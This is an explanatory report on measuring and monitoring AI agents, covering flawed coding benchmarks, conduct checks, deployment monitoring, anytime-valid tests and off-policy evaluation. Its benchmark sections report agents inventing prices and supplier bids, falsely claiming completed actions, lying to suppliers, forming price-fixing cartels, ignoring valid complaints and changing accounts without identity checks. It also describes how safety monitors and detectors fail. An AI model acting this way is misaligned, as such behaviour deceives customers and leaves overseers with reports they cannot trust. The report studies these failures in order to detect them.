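Newer benchmarks show that the most obvious flaw, passing an agent that does nothing, is avoidable. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents on tasks that span several online services, and a do-nothing agent passes none of 397 tasks. Its developers judged that the benchmark meets 28 of the 33 checklist items that apply to it.

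### Rejecting correct work, and remembering the answers

In 2024, OpenAI tried to clean up SWE-bench by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, mostly of two types. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

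The audit targeted problems that models often failed, so 59.4% overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. But that share of the audited problems is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models solved tasks that looked nearly impossible, apparently because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model identified in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of the task text. Backtests suffer from the same kind of leakage, through news the model has already read rather than solutions to the tasks. *SWE-bench Verified*,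 a profile of the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, now labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models' pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An audit led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict and others too lax, so a model's score could be too low or too high.

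### Passing code that maintainers would refuse

Even sound tests measure only whether code works, but a project's maintainers also have to keep working with it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgments. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, without telling them who or what had written each one.

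Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%, so that a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Merge rates were 35 points lower than the automatic test scores before this adjustment and 24 points lower after it, with a standard error of 2.7 on the adjusted gap. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

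Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or did not properly fix the reported problem. This evidence is considerably stronger than that from METR's earlier study, from 2025, in which its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 much larger tasks. But in the newer study, the agents had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

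Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' standards into the check. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*) recruited maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers marked a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging a change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change scores the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

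Several features of the method would be useful elsewhere:

- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code. If they pass there, they would not have caught the fault.
- Limits on the files and the number of lines that an agent may change catch unwanted side effects.
- A language model adapts the tests to the names used in the agent's solution, so that a correct fix with a different function name can pass.
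- Each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, and then checks that a valid but unusual solution doesn't fail.

Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro. A language model still judges some of the criteria, and it can make mistakes.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. The other six models in that comparison scored between 17.7% and 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. The share of mergeable changes is at least as high as the score, because a mergeable change can still lose points for style.

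When the benchmark launched, Cognition had no plans to publish the tasks because it wanted to keep them out of training data. This also makes the benchmark hard for outsiders to assess. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rated the benchmark's previous version "Not enough info".

### A correct result reached by improper steps

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a full score on τ-bench might be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. An agent could break the shop's policy by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm, and still leave the database as expected. It could also tell her that the refund will arrive tomorrow when it takes a week, which wouldn't change the database either.

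Cao and colleagues counted such cases. They had GPT-5 read each τ-bench conversation and check whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered her questions. They no longer counted a success if it involved any violation. The results for the online shop were as follows.

| Model | One attempt | One attempt, no violations | All four attempts | All four attempts, no violations |
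|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |

Across the shop and the airline, between 27% and 78% of each model's successes involved a violation. In the shop, Mistral's model did better than Kimi on results alone, but worse once conduct was counted. Among other faults, it invented prices and confirmation numbers. After a customer confirmed an action, GPT-5 sometimes promised to carry it out but never did.

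The researchers read all 131 flagged airline successes themselves and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the flags. That suggests few false alarms in those cases, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, which may have contributed to its better result. An unanswered question counts the same as a forbidden refund, so the count doesn't measure how much harm the agents would have done.

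Misconduct can also improve the measured result. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulation, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a virtual year. According to TechFeed, the only score is the final bank balance, and Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average of $11,182 over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes the model inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. It also describes the model breaking agreements with rival agents, which happened in the Arena, a separate contest between agents where Opus 5 finished second.

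Other models behaved similarly. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. Honesty may not explain the lower earnings, because at its highest effort setting the model also had to condense its memory more than twice as often.

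These agents were under unusual pressure. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work for Anthropic, quotes an Arena prompt with a threat to shut down agents that earned too little. The simulations therefore don't show how often an agent would lie in a real business. But the bank balance, though correct in every run, didn't show how the agent had earned the money. A bank that scored its refund agent on money saved would have the same problem, since the agent could save money by ignoring valid complaints.

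### Grading the steps as well

The obvious response is to grade the whole trajectory. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that does this without human labels. A language model extracts rules from the agent's instructions, and a series of judges then checks the trajectory against them. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on a successor to τ-bench.

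Many of the violations were trivial. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade but rarely matters. But the checking tool also found seven cases in which OpenAI's o4-mini changed a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity. A bank would want to know about all seven, even if every customer was genuine.

Reading a trajectory took about nine model calls and 139 seconds, and cost about two cents. A bank could therefore check 10,000 conversations a day for about $190. Staff time is the bigger constraint, since a tool that flags most successful conversations produces more alerts than anyone can review. Sharma and colleagues suggest ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates, because one mistake can break several overlapping rules.

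Reading the trajectory can't replace the end-state check either. At one plausible threshold, the AgentPex judge that checks behavioural rules flagged only 48% of the conversations that failed on the final result. Some database errors don't show in the conversation.

Grading is least reliable when it compares the agent's steps with a reference path. AgentPex predicts a plan for each task and penalises departures from it. In one airline case, the agent cancelled the right two bookings, and the tool marked it down for not looking them up again afterwards. A second lookup may be good practice, but the requirement came from the predicted plan. If the refund agent has to look up the transaction, the merchant and the customer's history, it can do so in six orders, and a check that required one order would reject the other five. Cao and colleagues found a related fault in τ-bench itself, where some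 task definitions left out legitimate ways of handling a request.

A better approach is to specify what must happen and what must not, and leave the rest to the agent. ToolSandbox, a benchmark described in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), checks for required milestones and forbidden events. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) reports ordinary success alongside a stricter measure:

valid success = success × (1 if no forbidden change took effect, otherwise 0)

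For the refund agent, forbidden changes could include paying before an identity check, exceeding a limit or altering another customer's account. Ordinary code can check for all of these in the logs, and the rule accepts the lookups in any of their six possible orders. These checks would not catch a false statement to a customer, so the bank would still need a judge or a person to read some of the messages.

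These checks are useful only if their results are counted. τ-bench can also check individual actions, but most of its tasks leave those checks out of the main score, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026). *AutoOntologyBench* logs forbidden requests that the system blocked, but doesn't count them as violations. A bank should report blocked requests separately, because an agent that often attempts forbidden payments is safe only as long as the block works.

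## Monitoring outcomes after deployment

End-state checks don't cover live requests, so once the refund agent serves real customers, the bank has to learn from what happens afterwards. A customer may write in again about the same charge, or a member of staff may reverse the payment. Monitoring links such events to the agent's actions in five steps:

1. Record. The bank logs each action, what the agent knew at the time, and the version of the model, prompt and tools.
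2. Attach. It links later events to that record: reversals, complaints, reopened cases, staff corrections and losses.
3. Review. Experts grade a sample of cases, including some that no later event has drawn attention to.
4. Test. A statistical test checks whether the failure rate has changed.
5. Respond. Staff restrict, repair or withdraw the agent.

Monitoring depends on records made while the agent is running, because nobody can reconstruct them later. In their survey of trading agents, Ren and colleagues list ten things a reviewer may need, such as what the agent had stored in its memory, who approved an order, and a broker's statement to compare with the agent's own account. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

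The firm that deploys the agent generally has to keep this record itself, because the model's vendor sees too little of the agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably tell which of its customers' requests belong to the same piece of work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends linking every user report to the trajectory behind it.

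### What deployers have measured

T-Tech has a support agent that answers questions about a referral programme. The company tracks repeat contact separately from closed conversations, because closing a conversation doesn't always solve the customer's problem. In an eight-day trial described in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026), the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, but the rate of repeat contact was 28.9% within 48 hours and 39.8% within five days.

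After launch, the share of consultations closed without an operator rose to between 84% and 88%, and customers' average rating stayed at about 4.1. Meanwhile, experts found errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or about one in eight, which neither measure would have revealed. Most of the errors were probably minor, since an earlier review had found critical errors in only 0.7% of 722 cases.

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, runs five support agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank logs the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every tool call. A new version starts with 1% to 5% of traffic while staff watch its error rate, customer satisfaction and how often it hands cases to people. Graders give the developers quick feedback on each version. Live results arrive more slowly but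 can expose problems that the graders miss, such as low satisfaction among one group of customers.

The measured success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A model read the transcripts and judged 91% to 92% of sessions at least partly successful among users with at least intermediate expertise. Only 28% to 33% met a stricter standard, which required full success and firm evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. The true rate of full success could be higher, because some users get what they want and leave without confirming it. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone went on to use the code.

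### Customers who say nothing

Few customers rate a service, and those who do may differ from those who don't. In T-Tech's trial, customers rated 8.8% of the agent's conversations, and 20.4% of those ratings were negative. Without an assumption about the unrated conversations, the share that left customers dissatisfied could be anywhere from 2% to 93%.

Outcome signals can also conflict. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 680,676 support chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, most of them handled by people. Customers rated only 17% of the chats, and 43% of the chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. When an AI agent took over standard requests, ratings for those chats fell substantially while repeat contact barely changed, so a manager who tracked only repeat contact would have missed the customers' dissatisfaction.

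*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that dissatisfied users can abandon an agent that passes every benchmark, and that the only sign is an unexplained fall in use.

Interruptions are also an ambiguous measure of how well an agent serves its users. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. It probably did not serve experienced users worse, since they were also more likely to let it act without approving each step. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, but 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone.

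The bank can learn about silent customers by choosing some at random and checking their cases. A phone survey is weaker because many of them won't answer.

### Which action caused the result

Suppose a customer complains two months after a refund. The agent read her request, looked up the transaction, made the payment and drafted a letter, which an employee then edited. The complaint is about the whole case and may not show which step went wrong.

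Automatic methods for finding the faulty step are not yet reliable. On a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method that Ren and colleagues cite found the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) improves on earlier methods at finding the step, but every method it tested was still much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. Longer logs typically make the problem harder.

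Even coding agents are hard to judge by later events, although they should be the easiest case because software projects keep a history of every line. Developers undo changes for many reasons, including redesigns, so *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not treat reversals as a main outcome. Rejection is also a poor sign of failure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of agents' rejected code changes reflected a clear failure by the agent.

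The same history can support different conclusions, depending on the analysis. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects to see how soon anyone modified them. They repeated the analysis with different but defensible choices, such as whether to count lines or whole changes. When they treated each line as independent evidence, they found that code by the autonomous agent Devin was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, but in only 3 after they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together. They found no difference when they compared code within projects. For agents under closer human supervision, the choices changed the size of the effect but rarely its direction.

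Like value-at-risk exceptions in a crisis, 500 complaints caused by one faulty letter template are not independent. A bank should decide how to group related events, and how long to follow each case, before it looks at the results.

Human edits also make it harder to attribute outcomes to the agent. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the later modifications to agents' code, by every count they used. If staff correct the refund agent's letters before sending them, a low complaint rate reflects the work of both. The bank should therefore keep the agent's draft as well as the final letter. To find out how much one step contributed, the bank would have to vary that step in re-runs or in a randomised comparison.

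### Results that arrive late

The slowest outcomes are often the most important. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes AI agents for insurance whose developers get feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses. If complaints take up to six months to arrive, last month's version of the refund agent can seem to cause fewer than last year's because many of its complaints haven't arrived yet. The bank can correct for this by comparing versions over the same length of time, for instance by counting only complaints made within 30 days of each refund.

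A surrogate index goes further and uses early signals to predict the late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed it for programmes such as job training, whose effects can take years to appear. The analyst needs two sets of data. The new data contain the treatment each person received and the early signals, but not the late outcome. The older data contain the early signals and the late outcome, and need not record the treatment. From the older data the analyst estimates

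index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

where Y is the late outcome, S the early signals and X what was known about each person beforehand. The analyst then computes the average index for treated and untreated people in the new data. The difference between the two averages is the estimated long-term effect.

For example, the bank's old records might show that 30% of customers who contacted it again within a week went on to have a complaint upheld, compared with 2% of other customers. If 20% of customers return within a week with the old version of the agent, the index predicts that 7.6% will have a complaint upheld (0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 2%). If only 10% return with the new version, it predicts 4.8%.

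The method requires three assumptions:

- The two groups are comparable apart from the treatment, after adjusting for X. Random assignment ensures this.
- The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early signals. This is called surrogacy.
- The early signals predict the late outcome equally well in the old and new data.

Surrogacy fails if the new version reduces repeat contact by leaving the phone number out of its letters. Some customers then give up and complain a few weeks later. If 6% of those who don't return within a week eventually have a complaint upheld, the new version's true rate is 8.4%, which is worse than the old version's even though the index predicted a large improvement. The bank could not have detected this from the two datasets because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome, as Athey and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 revision.

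The index can also overstate effects when something unrecorded influences both the early signals and the late outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows. For example, people with more free time may use a service more this week and also remain customers for longer. Persuading busy people to use it more this week would not give them more free time, so the index could overstate how much longer they would remain customers.

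Still, early signals often predict long-term outcomes well. Athey and colleagues used only the first six quarters of data from a Californian job-training experiment to estimate the programme's nine-year effect on employment. Their estimate was close to the measured effect, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experience of 15 online platforms. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

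Short-term metrics often fail to predict long-term outcomes in cases where a change affects quality. When Facebook removed filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a short-term measure but worsens the outcome that measure is meant to predict.

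According to Sigerson and colleagues, an elaborate index often does little better than an early measurement of the outcome itself. The bank could therefore start with complaints in the first 30 days as its surrogate. To backtest the surrogate, it should also follow every version's cases for the full six months and compare the predicted complaints with the actual ones.

### Measures that become targets

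Once managers reward a measure or developers train on it, the measure can improve even if the service doesn't. Gupta and colleagues note that a support team can usually raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to staff. Suppose 80% of customers have easy problems and 90% of them are satisfied, while only 40% of customers with hard problems are. The agent's satisfaction rate is 80%. If the agent hands every hard case to staff, its rate rises to 90%, although it serves nobody better. The bank can catch this by reporting the handover rate alongside satisfaction.

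T-Tech trained one version of its agent partly to match templates of operators' answers. In 74.2% of cases that weren't ties, a grader rated its answers closer to the templates than those of the version the company eventually deployed. With real customers, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the deployed version. Expert reviewers found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% for the deployed version.

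At least one measure should therefore not be used to train agents or set bonuses. Expert review of randomly chosen cases is a good candidate, because an agent can improve its score only by handling cases well or by persuading the experts that it did.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Firms often use automatic detectors to find harmful actions among a large number of ordinary ones. Suppose the refund agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A detector has 90% recall, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful actions, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It then produces

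- 100 × 0.90 = 90 true alerts
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine. Staff would need about 840 hours to check them all at five minutes each. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alerts to be genuine.

The detector is still far better than chance. If staff instead reviewed a random 1% of actions, about the same number, they would find one harmful action on average, and none 37% of the time.

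Random review is still necessary, because it is the only way to find the kinds of harm that the detector misses. But the detector leaves ten harmful actions among the roughly 990,000 it didn't flag, and a random review of 10,000 of these would miss all ten about 90% of the time. The bank would therefore learn very little about the detector's recall. It can also test the detector on known harmful cases that it plants, but real ones may look different.

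OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced far fewer alerts than this example. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. A 1% false alarm rate would have produced at least 100,000 alerts. A low number of alerts makes review practical, but it doesn't show how many incidents the monitor missed.

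A detector should also do better than flagging the same share of cases at random, which many reports don't check. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that withheld an agent's answer after warning signs such as repeated tool errors. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers and reduced wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. Withholding the same share at random would have reduced them to 37.1%, so only about 4 points of the 23-point reduction came from choosing which answers to withhold.

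Detectors may also stop working when the underlying model changes. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor tuned on one model did about as well as chance on another and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. It worked well again after retuning on the new model. A vendor's model update can therefore invalidate the monitor along with the agent's track record.

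### Sampling by risk

Reviewers find more errors if they concentrate on risky cases. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that some teams send low-confidence answers to experts and also review a random share of the rest. The raw error rate among reviewed cases then overstates the overall rate, because risky cases are overrepresented.

The standard correction weights each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of selection:

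estimated errors = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the errors found

Suppose the agent handles 100,000 requests in a month. The bank reviews half of the 2,000 riskiest and 1% of the other 98,000.

| Group | Requests | Reviewed | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Other | 98,000 | 980 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,980 | 110 | | 1,200 |

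The raw error rate is 110 out of 1,980, or 5.6%, but the weighted estimate is 1.2%. Most of the errors are in the group that looked safe. The weighted estimate is rough because each of the ten errors found in that group represents 100, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.8%. If the bank mainly wants to know the overall rate, it should move some of its reviews to that group.

The method works only if every request has a known, non-zero chance of review. That chance is unknown for cases that staff reviewed because a customer complained. The bank should investigate these cases, but it shouldn't count them as part of the random sample.

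### Testing for a change

Suppose the agent's failure rate has been 1%, and the bank wants to know quickly if it rises to 2%. If the bank ran an ordinary significance test every day and raised an alarm whenever the result was significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm would grow with each test. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that such tests assume a sample size fixed in advance. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a rolling test of a kind common in industry raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

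An anytime-valid test can be checked after every case without raising its false alarm rate. One such test multiplies likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each result is under the two failure rates. The product starts at 1, and each labelled case changes it:

- After a failure, the bank multiplies by 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.
- After a success, it multiplies by 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99.

The bank raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate it will accept. If α is 0.05, the threshold is 20.

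The test works like a series of bets on failures by a gambler who starts with $1. If the failure rate is still 1%, the bets are fair, because each one multiplies the gambler's money by an average of 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99) = 1. A gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The bank therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs the test.

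If the rate has risen to 2%, the product's logarithm grows on average by

0.02 × ln(2) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per case. It has to reach ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes roughly 765 labelled cases on average. The true average is somewhat higher because the last failure usually carries the product past 20. A sample of 765 cases would contain about 15 failures. The test needs about as many failures to detect a doubling from a much lower rate, so a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 78,000 cases.

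The guarantee also depends on how the bank sets up the test. If the true rate was 1.5% all along, the bets favour the gambler and a false alarm is eventually certain. The labelled cases must be a random sample, or the bank must adjust for how it chose them. Otherwise, reviewing riskier cases could raise an alarm even though the agent hasn't changed.

A late change takes longer to detect. After 1,000 cases at the old rate, the product will typically have fallen to about 0.04 and would need about 800 more cases at 2% to return to 1. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses this by combining tests that begin at different times, so that one starts near the change. It also describes a version that estimates the new failure rate from earlier cases, which is useful if the bank doesn't know how bad a fault might be.

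When a language model judge supplies the labels, an alarm may mean that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* therefore tests the judge on a separate stream of observations. This test kept false alarms within the chosen limit and detected the changes in the judge, including a subtle one that a conventional method missed.

E-backtesting applies this kind of test to financial risk forecasts. With a 99% value-at-risk model, each exception doubles the product and each ordinary day multiplies it by about 0.99. Detecting a true exception rate of 2% would take at least 765 trading days on average, or about three years. Detecting a rate of 5% would take roughly 120 to 150 days, so a supervisor could often act before the Basel test's twelve months were over.

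E-backtesting also works for expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, if the bank forecasts value-at-risk as well. At the 99% level, the day's multiplier is

1 − λ + λ × max(loss − VaR, 0) / [0.01 × (ES − VaR)]

where VaR and ES are the two forecasts and λ is the share of the gambler's money at stake, chosen before the day's result. If both forecasts are right, the fraction averages 1 and the bet is fair. If losses beyond value-at-risk are larger than forecast, it averages more than 1 and the product tends to grow, provided that λ is small enough.

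### Detecting harmful change without labels

Labels may arrive months late, so some methods use only the agent's inputs and outputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes two kinds, one of which is conformal test martingales. These measure how unusual each new case is compared with earlier ones and accumulate evidence against the assumption that nothing has changed. They require few assumptions about the data, but many of the changes they detect are harmless. For example, the refund agent might receive more requests about hotels every summer and handle them well.

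Harmful-shift detection looks only for changes that make performance worse. Without labels, it has to estimate errors, for example with a second model trained on old labelled cases to predict which new cases the main model will get wrong. The bank then tests whether the predicted error rate has risen. This assumes that the signs of failure stay the same. If fraudsters start to submit false claims that look exactly like honest ones, the inputs and predicted errors may not change, and the bank will discover the problem only through later losses. The bank can therefore use methods without labels to decide when to review more cases, but not as a substitute for reviewing them.

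### Responding to an alarm

An alarm doesn't identify the cause, which may be a new version of the model, an edited prompt, a different mix of customers or a change to the judge. The bank can still reduce the damage while it investigates by returning to the previous version, lowering the agent's payment limit or sending more cases to staff.

Handing cases to staff works better before customers become frustrated. In Alibaba's experiment, Wang and colleagues found that workers preserved service quality when they took over because of a technical problem, but did less well when software passed them a chat because the customer was already frustrated. In those chats, the workers sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution.

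Some actions can't be undone by the time monitoring detects them. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For these actions, the bank needs controls that work before the agent acts, such as human approval or a spending limit.

Interventions also change the data. If staff correct a wrong refund before the customer notices, the case will look like a success in every later record. The bank should log the original error and the correction separately. Otherwise, a version of the agent that needs constant correction could appear as good as one that needs none.

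## Estimating a new policy's results from old logs

Monitoring measures only the version of the agent in use. Before switching to a new version, the bank would like to know how that version would have done on the cases already in the logs. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. It relies on cases where the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done, and uses them to represent the rest.

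This can work well when an agent chooses among a few recorded actions. It usually fails for long tasks and free text.

### Reweighting the record

Suppose the bank's old software decided 1,000 similar borderline claims at random, refunding 80% and refusing 20%. 560 of the 800 refunds (70%) and 170 of the 200 refusals (85%) turned out well, so the old policy's success rate was 73%. The new policy would refund 40% of such claims and refuse 60%.

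Each recorded case gets a weight:

W = new policy's probability of the recorded action / old policy's probability of it

A refund has a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and a refusal has a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The importance-sampling estimator averages the weighted outcomes:

estimate = (1/n) × sum of W × Y

where Y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. Here the sum is 560 × 0.5 + 170 × 3 = 790, so the estimated success rate is 79%.

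This estimator is right on average but sensitive to chance variation in the lottery. If the lottery had produced 220 refusals with the same success rates, the estimate would have been 83.4%. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, which would have given 834 / 1,050, or 79.4%. It is slightly biased in small samples but usually varies much less.

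The direct method uses no weights. The analyst fits a model m(x, a) that predicts the outcome of action *a* in case *x*, and averages its predictions over the actions the new policy would take:

estimate = average over cases of [sum over actions of π′(a | x) × m(x, a)]

where π′(a | x) is the new policy's probability of taking action *a* in case *x*. Any error in the model goes straight into the result. If a crude model predicts 80% success for both actions, the estimate is 80%.

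The doubly robust estimator corrects the direct estimate with the model's weighted errors on the recorded cases:

estimate = direct estimate + (1/n) × sum of W × (Y − m(x, a))

In the example, refunds did 10 points worse than the crude model predicted and refusals did 5 points better. The correction is (800 × 0.5 × −0.10 + 200 × 3 × 0.05) / 1,000, or −1 point, which brings the estimate back to 79%. With enough data, the doubly robust estimate is right if either the action probabilities or the outcome model is right. Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge in the same way but needs no weights, because it assumes the labelled cases come from the policy under evaluation.

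### What the estimators assume

| Estimator | Old policy's action probabilities | Overlap | No hidden causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Self-normalised | Needed, up to a common factor | Needed | Needed |
| Direct | Not needed | Needed unless the outcome model extrapolates correctly | Needed |
| Doubly robust | Needed unless the outcome model is right | Needed unless the outcome model extrapolates correctly | Needed |

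Overlap is the degree to which the recorded policy took the actions the new policy would take. If the old software never refused claims under $50, no weighting of the logs can show what would have happened if it had. A direct model will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from larger claims.

A hidden cause is something that influenced both the action and the outcome but isn't in the record. Suppose employees, rather than a lottery, had made the 200 refusals, and had refused customers who sounded evasive on the phone. The 85% success rate would apply only to customers like those. An agent that refused three times as many claims would turn away many honest people and probably do worse than 79%.

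When software chooses each action at random and logs the probabilities it used, those probabilities are known and no hidden factor can have influenced both the action and the outcome. Even then, the estimate describes the customers in the old logs and can't show how customers would change their claims in response to the new policy.

### How much the weights cost

Unequal weights waste data. The effective sample size is the number of independent, equally weighted observations that would be as informative as the data in hand:

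effective sample size = (sum of W)² / (sum of W²)

In the lottery example, this is 1,000² / 2,000, so the 1,000 records count as 500. If the old policy had refused only 1% of claims, each refusal would have weighed 60, and the same number of records would have counted as about 28.

For an agent that takes many steps, the weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its steps. The environment's own behaviour drops out of the ratio, because it responds in the same way to a given action whichever policy took it. But the spread of the weights multiplies too. Suppose the mean squared weight is 1.2 at each step, which is what happens when the old policy chooses one of two actions 80% of the time and the new one chooses it 62% of the time. Over 50 independent steps, the mean squared weight is

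1.2^50 ≈ 9,100

so the variance is about 9,100 times as large, and 10,000 logged trajectories are worth about one. Over 20 steps the factor is 38, and the same logs are worth about 260.

The average weight is still 1 after 50 steps, but a typical trajectory has a weight of about 0.02. The average depends on a few trajectories with very large weights, which a log of ordinary size may not contain. If it doesn't, the estimate will usually be too low, and it may look precise because the remaining weights are all small.

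For a set of 50-step logs to be worth half as many logs from the new policy, the mean squared weight per step must be below about 1.014. In the two-action case, the new policy could then move only from 80% to about 75%. Some estimators reduce the problem by weighting each reward only by the steps that came before it. This doesn't help the refund agent much, because the result that matters arrives after the last step.

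### Why text is harder still

A language model writes a letter one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a 200-token letter is like a 200-step trajectory. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^200 possible letters of that length. The old and new versions of an agent will almost never write the same letter.

Landesberg and Narayan simulated this with exact probabilities, which ruled out measurement error. They generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens and measured how often the old policy produced text typical of the new one. For medium and large policy changes, that share fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. Importance sampling's error rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5, even though the simulated outcome depended only on the first token. When they generated fresh text from the new policy instead, the error stayed near 0.01 at every length.

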